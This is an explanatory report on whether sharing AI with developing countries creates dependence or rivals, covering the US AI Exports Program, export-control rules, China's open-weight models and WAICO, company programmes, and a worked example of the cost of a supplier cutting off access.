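# Does sharing AI with developing countries make them dependent or turn them into rivals?

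## What AI benefit-sharing is and why its long-term effects are disputed

AI benefit-sharing is the deliberate effort to speed up other countries' access to the economic and social benefits of artificial intelligence. This definition follows *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. A government might pay for data centres abroad, or a company might let foreign hospitals use its software at a discount. The supplier is the state or company that provides the technology or money, and the recipient is the country that receives it.

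The word "deliberate" excludes ordinary trade and free downloads, which already spread AI widely. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. Dennis and colleagues therefore list redundancy among the problems with benefit-sharing, because markets might deliver much the same benefits anyway. This complicates any claim about long-term effects, which requires comparing what happened with what the market would have delivered without sharing, and nobody can observe the latter.

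*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) uses a more demanding definition. It defines benefit-sharing as the fair distribution of AI's gains under conditions of safety, and makes the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities one of three pillars. This is a reasonable goal, but the GovAI wording works better for studying effects, because a definition that requires sharing to be fair and safe excludes any programme that leaves its recipient worse off.

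### Models, compute and who holds the copy

The core of an AI system is its model, a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets these weights. A computer runs the model on a vast store of examples, checks its output against them, and adjusts the weights to make the next attempt slightly better. Some of the largest known collections of training text hold more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 128 million books' worth. Running the model afterwards means using the finished weights to produce answers from new inputs. Developers can also fine-tune a finished model by training it a little further on a smaller set of examples, such as ones in Swahili or about local crop diseases.

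Many countries can afford to run AI models that they could never afford to train. Training and running a model both use compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply, but training a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) takes an enormous amount at once. Estimates in the GovAI report put the cost of compute for training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Running a model costs very little per answer, but the total grows with use. In early 2025, a software developer's moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, which was 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia, though prices were falling fast.

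There are two main ways to use a model that someone else has trained. With hosted access, the model stays on the supplier's computers. Users type into an app, or their own software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. The supplier can watch the traffic, filter the answers, slow the service or switch it off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable chips can download, run and modify them without further permission. Users download the weights for free but have to pay for the compute to run the model.

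The practical difference is how easily the supplier can take back what it has shared. A company can end hosted access in an afternoon, but it cannot recall model weights that thousands of people have copied. Open weights also make misuse harder to prevent and to trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), a digest of that year's International AI Safety Report.

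### Three things to share, and three reasons to share them

Dennis and colleagues classify benefit-sharing by what is shared. The first category is the resources used to build AI: compute, data, skilled people, and knowledge of how to train models. Each is worth much less alone than in combination. For example, chips are of little use to a country without engineers, and engineers often emigrate. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India still worked there.

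A supplier can instead share access to finished systems, through subsidies, lower prices in poorer countries or open-weight releases. In January 2025, a year of ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month, cost at least a fifth of average annual income in the poorest group of states. Cheaper subscriptions would still not reach the roughly one-third of people worldwide who lack reliable internet access. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% of the population was online in 2023.

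A supplier can also share the money it makes from AI. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would pledge in advance to give away part of their profits above some very high threshold. Governments could tax AI profits and increase their aid budgets, or set up an international fund that holds shares in AI companies and pays out the dividends. Recipients can spend cash on whatever they need most, which may have nothing to do with AI, so its effect on their technical abilities depends almost entirely on how they choose to spend it.

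There are three motives for sharing AI. The first is economic growth and better public services in poorer countries. The second is technological self-determination, by which Dennis and colleagues mean a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs and without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical. A leading state may share AI to win partners and markets, to persuade other governments to adopt safety standards, to strengthen common defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, or to give other states less reason to race.

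Governments have been open about their geopolitical motive for sharing AI. The White House executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) commits the United States to spreading American AI abroad to "secure our continued technological dominance" and to reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries. It does not aim to reduce dependence on American technology. Recipient countries tend to have different priorities. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) contrasts advanced countries' concern with breakthroughs, competitive advantage and security with developing countries' concern with access, skills and local uses. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes African developers' choice of model as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency.

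There is also a moral case that does not depend on anyone's motive. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues from human rights, global justice and several other grounds that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, though other considerations may outweigh that claim in a particular case. The paper treats the method of sharing as an open empirical question, so its argument does not show how a given offer will change the recipient country's incentives.

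### Reliance and rivalry

One fear is that recipients will come to rely on the supplier, which will then exploit that reliance. Dennis and colleagues raise this possibility by analogy with states that already extract concessions through their control of oil or financial infrastructure. In their scenario, a state accepts access to foreign AI systems on good terms and, over time, builds public services and parts of its economy around them. The supplier's government then threatens to cut off access unless the state adopts a policy it would otherwise have refused.

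Even without bad intentions, a supplier could lose interest and break its promise, which may leave a country that had planned around the promise more vulnerable than if nobody had made it. A leading state could also coerce others without first sharing anything, by imposing new export controls on technology that would have spread through trade and then offering to ease them in return for concessions. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the G7 group of rich democracies, calls present access "fragile and reversible" because a small number of providers can withdraw it. Its authors include researchers from Brazil and South Africa.

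The other fear is that sharing creates rivals. It gives resources to organisations that want to compete at the frontier, and in a more crowded field each developer feels more pressure to cut safety testing short and release first. States may also become more competitive. A country that lags far behind may see no point in an AI race, but if it receives enough help to close part of the gap, it may decide it has a chance. Sharing could also discourage a lagging state from racing. If it expects a share of the benefits whoever wins, it has less to lose by falling behind and may prefer to save its money. Dennis and colleagues describe both effects and do not claim to know which is larger. Misuse is a separate worry, because a criminal group can do damage with a downloaded model without its country becoming anyone's competitor.

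The same report raises both fears. It concedes that some supporters of benefit-sharing want more AI developers in poorer countries, even though this might worsen a race. A footnote adds that a supplier's power to coerce looks bad to those who care about self-determination but may look good to those with geopolitical aims. In a summary published under the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis write that leading states may regard the influence that dependence brings as "a positive feature".

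The dispute over the long-term effects of sharing AI is partly about which effects to want, and evidence on outcomes cannot settle that part. Suppose that ten years from now a lower-income country runs its clinics and tax offices on an American model that it could not replace. Someone who wanted growth would ask whether the clinics had improved, and might be satisfied. Someone who wanted self-determination would call the programme a failure, while an American official who wanted a reliable partner would probably call it a success. Now suppose that the country has instead learned to train strong models of its own and sells them to its neighbours in competition with American companies. The person who wanted self-determination would then call the programme a success and the official would probably call it a failure, while the person who wanted growth might be satisfied in either case.

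American policy has reflected both views. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, the Biden administration proposed worldwide rules on access to compute in January 2025 to protect America's lead. The Trump administration rescinded them and turned to promoting exports.

The rest of the dispute is factual. Dependence and rival capability are separate quantities, so a country can become less dependent without becoming more of a rival. Dependence is a recipient's exposure to lasting loss if the supplier cuts it off, after it has adjusted as well as it can. Rival capability is its ability to build, sell or use advanced AI against the supplier's wishes. A country has plenty of both if its companies train competitive models on imported chips that it cannot replace, and little of either if it barely uses AI.

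### Sharing benefits and sharing power

*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024), an essay on what the US government might offer other states, distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Justen uses "benefit-sharing" more narrowly, for sharing that leaves the balance of power between supplier and recipient roughly unchanged. Power-sharing strengthens the recipient enough to shift that balance. His examples of power-sharing include the weights of a frontier model, offensive military technology, and a veto over how the supplier develops or deploys its most important systems. The GovAI definition of benefit-sharing does not distinguish between the two.

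Justen calls the distinction blurry and gives the example of a financial investment. This is a very clear case of benefit-sharing, but a very lucrative investment that the United States could never take back starts to look like a transfer of power. The distinction is blurry because it depends on a gift's effect on relative power, which varies with the size of the gift, whether the supplier can reverse it, and what the recipient does with it. One country might spend its cloud credits on a ministry's chatbot, while another might use the same credits to give engineers their first experience of training a large model, and nobody could reliably tell which would happen when the agreement was signed.

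Justen also lists ways to share AI without giving up a lead. A supplier can offer a narrow medical model instead of a general one, or a general model that is one to three generations old. It can also monitor use, limit the speed, or keep the power to end access. He adds that a benefit the supplier can easily revoke requires more trust from the recipient, who has to believe that access will last. At least for hosted models, the terms that reassure a supplier worried about rivals therefore often alarm a recipient worried about coercion. Publishing the weights eases the recipient's worry, but the supplier gives up control of the model.

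### Which countries

How seriously to take either fear depends on the country, and "developing" covers a wide range of countries. Dennis and colleagues use the World Bank's ceiling for low- and middle-income economies, which was a gross national income of $14,005 per person in 2023. This includes states below $1,145, where electricity and internet connections are often the first obstacle, as well as India, Brazil, and even China, which matters to this subject mainly as a supplier. Other researchers define the group by region. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) describes a "Global AI Majority" that lives mainly in Africa, Latin America, and South and Southeast Asia.

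The poorest states are unlikely to become AI rivals. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) points out that high public debt leaves many governments little room for expensive AI industrial policy, though they can still adopt the technology. India, by contrast, is among the countries building significant AI capability, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) describe India as OpenAI's second-largest market and suggest that it could use that position to demand better terms. Still, no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

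Incomes in the Gulf states are well above the World Bank's ceiling, so these are not developing countries in this sense, but they give some idea of what a country does with foreign AI when money is not its main constraint. The United Arab Emirates has companies that pursue frontier capabilities, and Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, lists the Gulf states with China and India among the countries now expanding their own AI offers to the Global South.

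## What current programmes hand over and what they keep

An offer of AI to another country usually combines several things. A single agreement might include a loan, a data centre, chatbot subscriptions for civil servants and a course for engineers. If the two governments fell out, the subscriptions could stop the same day, but the engineers would keep what they had learned. To judge what an agreement will do to a recipient, it helps to ask how easily the supplier can take back each item, how much the recipient can learn from it, and how far the supplier can see or limit its use.

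### A scale of offers

| What the supplier offers | Can the supplier take it back? | What can the recipient learn? | Can the supplier see or limit its use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Not once the recipient has spent it, though later payments can stop. A loan also leaves a debt. | Anything or nothing, depending on what the money buys | Partly, through audits and spending rules |
| Free or cheap hosted access | Yes, within hours | How to use AI and build software on top of it, but little about how to make it | Yes. It can log requests, refuse them and block users. |
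| Cloud credits (prepaid time on the supplier's computers) | Yes, and credits usually expire anyway | A lot if engineers train or fine-tune models, little if they only run finished ones | Mostly. It knows who the customer is and how much compute they use. |
| A data centre that the supplier runs on local soil | Mostly. The building stays, but the supplier controls the software. | How to build, power and maintain a data centre | Yes, subject to local law |
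| Chips that the recipient owns | No, but it can refuse replacements, repairs and software updates | A lot, including how to train models, if the country has the engineers | Partly. It can demand reports and threaten to refuse further chips. |
| An open-weight model | No, though it can stop publishing new versions | How to run, adapt and study a strong model, but not how to train one from scratch | No, once someone has downloaded it |
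| Training of engineers | No, though the engineers may emigrate | Anything from writing prompts to building models, depending on the course | No |
| Training methods | No | How to build strong models, given enough compute to practise | No |

Apart from money, which can buy most of the others, the items run roughly from the easiest to take back to the hardest. How much the recipient learns does not follow the same order. Suppose a university in Nairobi uses cloud credits to train a Swahili speech model. When the credits run out, it loses access to the chips, but it can keep the finished weights if it has downloaded them, and its engineers now know how to train a model. A ministry that downloads a much stronger open-weight model can keep it for ever but may learn almost nothing about how to make one. Being able to end an arrangement therefore gives a supplier that fears rivals only limited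 protection, because it cannot take back what people have learned.

Customers with hosted access can also learn more than the supplier intends. Their engineers can put many questions to a strong model and train a weaker one to imitate its answers, a technique called distillation. The leading American companies forbid customers to build competing models this way, and they can look for attempts because the requests pass through the companies' computers.

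Even a permanent gift of chips or models loses value with time, because chips wear out and newer models overtake older ones within months. The recipient will soon want a replacement, which the supplier can refuse to provide. A supplier that hands over a copy gives up control of how it is used now, but keeps some influence because it controls the next version. How much influence it keeps depends on whether anyone else sells something similar.

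### The American AI Exports Program

The US government promotes American AI to foreign buyers through the American AI Exports Program, established under Executive Order 14320 of July 2025. The government now calls it the American SI Exports Program in official documents because an order of September 29, 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, as EXIM, the government's export-credit bank, explains on its website.

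*American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), issued by the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, invited groups of companies to assemble "full-stack" packages for sale abroad. Each package had to cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data preparation, models, security, and applications for a field such as health or farming. American officials then offer foreign governments and companies a menu of approved packages. A group did not need a buyer when it applied, but it had to name a target country or region and the foreign competition there.

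The rules keep most of each package in American hands. The department presumes that the hardware is acceptable if at least 51% of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States, though it may approve a package that falls short. Americans must own and control at least 51% of any company whose model is in the package. But an American company could still build a package on a foreign open-weight model, such as a French one, if it installed, adapted and supported the model.

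Chinese open-weight models have no such route, because the department will not approve any model from a company based in or controlled by a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. The same restriction applies to subcontractors and local partners, so a package would be ineligible if the firm installing it in Lusaka had a Chinese majority owner. These rules apply to the sellers and do not require the buyer to give up Chinese models elsewhere.

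In exceptional cases, the programme lets a foreign company, designated a National Champion Enterprise, supply the models or the largest share of the hardware layer, but only in a package for its own country. An Indian model developer could join American companies in selling to India, for example, but the US government would not promote the same combination in Kenya. The White House press release *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents the programme as a demonstration that American technology "directly strengthens and builds domestic AI capabilities". That may well be true of a company that wins a place, since it would gain customers and experience. The programme would not help it compete abroad, although it could still export on its own.

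The rules also leave open who will own the system. Applicants have to explain which companies will build, own and operate it, but one package might sell chips outright to a state-owned company while another rents out a service from computers in Virginia. Workforce training is optional. The programme therefore has no fixed place on the scale, and the department's approval of a package is little guide to what a buyer would learn from it.

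*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one approved package. Salesforce, a business-software company, offers AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents run in Salesforce's own cloud on American infrastructure and use both its own models and other companies'. This is hosted access, and a government that bought it would learn to automate its offices but learn little about building the underlying models.

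In early December 2026, the programme was still very new, and there was hardly any record from which to judge its effects on buyers. Companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), and the department approved the first 33 packages on November 16. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft and IBM, and several lead more than one. Approval brings help with marketing but does not award a contract, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). A second route, which the department scheduled to open on November 30, lets companies seek support for a particular foreign deal and supply only the layers it needs.

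All the listed benefits of approval, which include introductions to foreign officials, priority in the review of export licences and referrals to government lenders, go to the sellers. The department guarantees none of these benefits, and approval does not guarantee an export licence. A foreign government could choose an approved package and the US government could still refuse to license the export of the chips.

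### Finance and help with adoption

Much of the public money behind the programme comes as export credit, meaning loans, guarantees and insurance that help foreign customers buy American goods. EXIM (2026) launched a scheme for AI exports in May. For exports that the Commerce Department has approved, the bank relaxes its usual requirements for American content and counts some foreign-made parts towards the amount it will finance. It says the changes would increase its support by more than $80 million, or about a third, apparently for a single illustrative deal.

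The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* reports that EXIM is allowed up to $135 billion in outstanding loans and had used about $34.1 billion. The remaining $100 billion or so is available for exports of every kind, from aircraft to power stations, not just AI. When the article appeared, the bank had not announced a sum for AI, nor any interest rates or loan lengths.

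With export credit, the recipient country may never handle the money. Typically the lender pays or insures the American exporter, and the buyer receives equipment or a service along with a debt. EXIM requires reasonable assurance of repayment, which is likely to favour the Gulf and the richer parts of Asia over heavily indebted African states. A buyer may also still owe money on chips after they become obsolete.

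Some of the other American help is closer to aid. At the summit in India, the White House announced a new Treasury fund at the World Bank to help countries overcome barriers to AI adoption. It also announced a Tech Prosperity Corps within the Peace Corps, the agency that sends American volunteers abroad, to help public services use AI applications. Volunteers who work beside local staff can pass on skills that nobody can later take away. But these are mostly skills in using finished products, so they would help a country adopt AI much more than compete in it.

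Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the summit that sovereignty means "owning and using best-in-class technology" for the benefit of one's people, and urged countries to seek strategic autonomy instead of full self-sufficiency. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes the American offer as a way for partners to build "sovereign" capabilities on top of American chips, cloud services and models while sensitive data stays within their borders. Keeping data at home gives it some protection from foreign governments and companies, but a hospital in Accra that stores its records locally will still lose its AI service if the supplier turns off the model.

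Other official statements share the executive order's aim of spreading American AI abroad. EXIM's launch announcement lists among the president's goals that "our allies are building on American technology". In an International Trade Administration press release, William Kimmitt, an under-secretary at Commerce, hoped for global AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values". The administration's AI Action Plan, as quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, adds that deals should meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards".

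The published terms are looser than these aims suggest, since they do not require a buyer to stay with American suppliers. Any lasting dependence would have to come from the cost of switching suppliers once a country had built its services around a package.

It is also unclear how much the programme will add. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns that the programme could become a way to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway, and argues that the government should treat it as economic statecraft. If industry would have pursued most of the deals without it, the programme would hardly count as benefit-sharing. The buyers might still become dependent on American suppliers, but the programme would not be the cause.

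### Who may own the chips

Export controls affect which offers on the scale a country can accept, whatever companies want to sell it. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which is in charge of these controls, issued a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It also formally repealed the Biden administration's worldwide limits on compute, which the government had never enforced.

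The rule introduces a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The stated reason is that these countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion, meaning that someone passes the chips on to a forbidden user. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company that meets them can therefore bring chips into its data centre in Brazil without this licence, while a Brazilian company has to apply for one and may be refused.

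The exemption makes sense as a precaution against smuggling, because American companies may well be easier for the agency to police. As a side effect, these five countries can get a data centre run by an American company more easily than they can get their own chips. That pushes them towards offers that the supplier can withdraw and from which they learn less. The effect matters most in Brazil and Indonesia, which are large enough that local companies might want to train models themselves.

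A company that owns its chips is still subject to American rules. Under the new rule, exporters face restrictions when they supply overseas data centres that rent out significant amounts of compute to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The operators must check their customers' identity and ownership. Commerce also says it will consider penalties, such as import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion. A supplier can thus limit the use of chips it no longer owns, but it relies on customer checks and the threat of penalties, whereas a cloud company could close an account.

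Governments can also negotiate over chips one deal at a time. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement that allows exports of tens of billions of dollars of advanced chips to Qatar. The United States is granting permission to buy, which Qatar has the money and energy to use. The same permission would be of little help to a low-income country that could not pay for the chips or the electricity.

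### China's offer

China's offer includes more that a supplier cannot take back, mainly because Chinese companies publish the weights of strong models. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone run, modify and sell it, and train other models on its answers. It also published a paper explaining some of its training methods. A clinic in Ghana that runs R1 on its own computers sends nothing to DeepSeek, but one that uses DeepSeek's app has ordinary hosted access.

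These releases are mostly commercial decisions. They become part of benefit-sharing when somebody builds a programme around them, for instance by paying for the compute to run the models or by teaching engineers to adapt them.

In July 2026 China's President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to the China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Divided equally among a hundred countries, that would be ten places a year each. Ten well-trained engineers could substantially help a small country's university or digital ministry, but they would not make the country a rival to anyone. The effect also depends on what the trainees study. A two-week seminar on AI policy and a doctorate in machine learning could each count as one place, but only the doctorate would teach someone to build models.

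Xi made the pledge at a conference in Shanghai, where China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more joined shortly afterwards and that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. Fudan University (2026) lists Vietnam, Togo and Tanzania among the countries that signed on July 31.

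So far WAICO has offered membership more than technology. Its agreement sets out broad aims, which Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says include promoting international cooperation and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". These aims do not commit China to providing a set quantity of chips, money or models. The conference that produced the agreement also produced an AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan, which the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) lists among the key outcomes.

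Membership of WAICO may still be worth having even if it brings no chips, because it gives a government that cares about self-determination a seat in an organisation that might one day write standards. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi called WAICO a response to the call of the Global South. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the same audience that AI cannot be left to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Five months earlier, Kratsios had urged the summit in India to reject global governance of AI. How much say members will have in an organisation that China founded and hosts will depend on its governance rules.

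China also sells infrastructure. Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and chips, opened a public cloud service in Egypt in 2024. This ranks the same on the scale as a cloud run by Microsoft, because Huawei can see who its customers are and can end the service. Open weights and training are the irrevocable parts of China's offer. A country that rents everything is as exposed with a Chinese company as with an American one.

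Recipients can also combine the two countries' offers. A company in São Paulo can run a Chinese open-weight model on an American cloud. It then relies on the United States for compute but does not need China's continued consent to use the model. Brazil and Indonesia are founding members of WAICO and also important markets for American cloud companies.

### Company programmes and pooled compute

AI companies also make agreements directly with governments. OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, saying it wanted to spread "democratic AI". It offers to help governments build data centres in their own countries and to supply versions of ChatGPT that suit local languages and needs. In return, it asks partner countries to invest in Stargate, its own data-centre project. The first agreement was with the United Arab Emirates, for a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati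 company G42 would build it, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle would operate it. Emirati engineers will probably learn a lot about building and powering a very large data centre. Whether they learn to train frontier models depends on how much of its own work OpenAI does there and whom it allows to take part.

In India, OpenAI has given something much simpler to far more people. From November 4, 2025, it offered a free year of ChatGPT Go, a basic subscription that normally cost 399 rupees (less than $5) a month, to anyone in the country who signed up during a limited period. This kind of free hosted access is the easiest to end, because it expires automatically. The earliest free years were due to run out in November 2026, when users would have to decide whether to pay. By then they would have had a year's practice in using AI, and OpenAI would have gained potential customers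 and, unless users had opted out, conversations on which it could train new models.

Recipients might worry less about having their access revoked if no single supplier controlled the computers. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, recommended a global fund that would use money and in-kind contributions from governments and companies to give poorer countries access to shared compute, including for training and fine-tuning models. It also recommended a network of centres to develop skills. A researcher who trained a model through such a fund would learn much the same as one using a company's cloud credits, but would be less likely to lose access because one company changed its mind.

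Pooling would not remove the exposure entirely. A fund that bought American chips might still need American licences to install them in some member countries, and donated cloud credits would last only as long as companies kept donating. The fund would protect its members best if it owned its chips, kept them in several countries and had enough money to replace them, but this would cost much more than passing on spare capacity from existing data centres.

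### Models that suppliers hold back

None of the five layers in the American exports programme requires a company to hand over a model's weights or explain how it trained the model, and the leading American companies generally keep both secret for their strongest models. Sometimes these companies also withhold hosted access. In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking, so that they could use it to secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

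A restricted release can be sensible and still leave some countries worse protected than others. The selected organisations could start repairing their software before attackers had similar tools. Everyone else who uses the same software benefits once they install the repairs. But a bank or tax office that runs custom software gets no benefit unless someone with access checks it, and institutions in poorer countries are probably less likely to have access themselves.

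Two months later Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The US Commerce Department had restricted exports of Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, but lifted the restrictions at the end of June after reviewing national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Either the company or its government can therefore cut off foreign users' access to a hosted model. A recipient that negotiates only with the company may get a promise of continued access that the company cannot keep.

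## How access becomes dependence

The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic's older models stayed online throughout. Many customers probably lost some work and then carried on. This interruption was much less serious than the lasting loss that defines dependence. A country can use a lot of foreign AI without depending on it much, provided it could quickly switch to something nearly as good.

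### Unequal gains and the power to stop trade

Ordinary trade exposes people to loss too. If Kenya could no longer buy Japanese cars, Kenyan drivers would be worse off, though they could buy Korean ones. The economist Albert Hirschman built a theory of political power on this fact in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). A country that gains from trade loses if the trade stops, so a partner that can stop it has some power over that country. The power is greatest when one side has much more to lose than the other. One of his main examples was Nazi Germany, which in the 1930s bought a large share of the exports of Bulgaria and its neighbours, often at generous prices. Bulgaria could not easily have found other buyers, while Bulgarian goods were a tiny part of Germany's trade.

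Hirschman's theory implies that generosity in sharing AI can add to the supplier's power, even if the supplier never meant to gain influence. If an American company offers Rwanda's schools an AI tutor at a tenth of the market price, the schools gain more than they would at full price, so they would also lose more if the company withdrew it.

The supplier's power depends on how easily the recipient can replace what it loses. Keohane and Nye (2012), in *Power and Interdependence*, a standard text in international relations, distinguish sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much an outside change can hurt a country before it alters its policies in response. Vulnerability is how much the change can still hurt it afterwards. In their example, two countries each import 35% of their petroleum. A price rise hurts both at first, but a country that can switch to domestic fuel at moderate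 cost is much less vulnerable than one that cannot. Dependence is very close to vulnerability in this sense.

Import shares alone don't show how vulnerable a country is, though people often quote them as if they did. Keohane and Nye point out that the United States imported about 85% of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and that nobody could tell whether this made it vulnerable without knowing what substitutes would cost. Fortune (2026) reports that the European Union relies on foreign countries for over 80% of its digital products and infrastructure. Europe would certainly feel a sudden cut-off, but that share doesn't show how much it would cost to replace what was lost.

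Much of the world's money and information now moves through networks in which a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that a government can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and domestic laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. It can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. They judged that the United States and its allies, acting together, could do both with the messaging network that banks use to arrange transfers. They thought the United States could use the internet only to watch, because it had no domestic institutions for shutting other states out.

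Hosted AI now looks more like the banking network. Requests from all over the world reach the computers of a few companies, which can record them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Anthropic stores the data for safety, but a government could demand it. The United States can also legally shut foreigners out through export controls, which it applied to particular models in June 2026.

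### What a cut-off would cost

Suppose a health ministry uses a foreign AI service to read X-rays and schedule appointments. The service is worth 100 a year to the ministry after paying the bill. (All figures here are invented.) The supplier then cuts the ministry off permanently. For six months, while the ministry moves to a substitute, it gets value at a rate of 20 a year. After that, the substitute is worth 70 a year. In the first year after the cutoff, the ministry gets 10 + 35 = 45, which is 55 less than it would have had with the original service.

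Now suppose the ministry had prepared by keeping its own copies of its data, testing an open-weight model on its X-rays and teaching some staff to run it. The switch takes one month, during which the ministry again gets value at a rate of 20 a year. The substitute is then worth 85 a year because the ministry has had time to adapt it. In the first year the ministry gets about 1.7 + 77.9 = 79.6, so it loses about 20.

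| | No preparation | Prepared substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the switch | 6 months | 1 month |
| Value during the switch, as a yearly rate | 20 | 20 |
| Value after the switch, per year | 70 | 85 |
| Loss in the first year | 55 | about 20 |
| Loss in each later year | 30 | 15 |

The bottom row is the best measure of dependence. Without preparation, the ministry loses 55 in the first year, of which 30 will recur every year and 25 comes from switching slowly. If the cut-off lasted only 18 days and the ministry waited it out, it would lose about 4. But it would not know on the first day how long the cut-off would last, and might start an expensive move it didn't need.

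Preparing also costs money. Over the five years after a permanent cut-off, the unprepared ministry would lose 175 and the prepared one about 80, so preparing would save about 95. If the ministry puts the chance of a permanent cut-off at 5% a year, being prepared is worth a little under 5 a year. If keeping the substitute ready would cost 10 a year, a ministry that counted only these expected losses would not pay for it. That might still be a mistake, because a ministry with a working substitute is also harder to threaten.

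A dependent recipient may still be better off than if it had refused the offer. Suppose the ministry got 50 a year from its own clerks and radiologists before the service arrived. After an unprepared switch it gets 45 in the first year, slightly less than under the old system, and 70 in each later year. The figure falls to 20 during the switch, rather than to 50, because the clerks have left. But the ministry has lost some of its freedom to say no. It would now be willing to concede a lot to avoid losing 175, which worries people who care about self-determination.

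### From reliance to leverage

For a supplier to extract concessions from a country by threatening to cut it off, as in the scenario from Dennis and colleagues, four things have to be true:

1. AI has spread into services that the country cannot easily do without.
2. Switching to another supplier or to an open-weight model is slow or costly.
3. The supplier can cut off this country without cutting off everyone else.
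4. The country's government believes that the supplier would do it.

A country can be dependent even if only the first two are true. It could then suffer badly from a bankruptcy or a war, but nobody would be in a good position to blackmail it.

### How far AI has spread into essential services

Businesses are adopting AI quickly. Fortune reports that Anthropic has over 300,000 business customers and that its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew more than ninefold in a year. Tata Consultancy Services, a large Indian IT company, has agreed to give Anthropic's model Claude to 50,000 of its employees across 56 countries. Anthropic says Tata will also build products on Claude for banks, healthcare and the public sector. A clinic that buys such a product from an Indian company may come to depend on an American model without dealing with an American supplier, and its government may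 not know about that dependence.

The number of customers is a poor guide to how much each one would lose if access ended. Clerks who use a chatbot to draft letters can go back to writing them themselves tomorrow. A tax agency would find it much harder to go back if an AI system had been choosing which returns to audit for five years and the staff who used to choose them had retired. Most of the evidence on adoption is about companies, and much of it is about rich countries. The poorest countries are probably the least exposed for now, since a state cannot move much of its administration to a chatbot if most of its people are offline.

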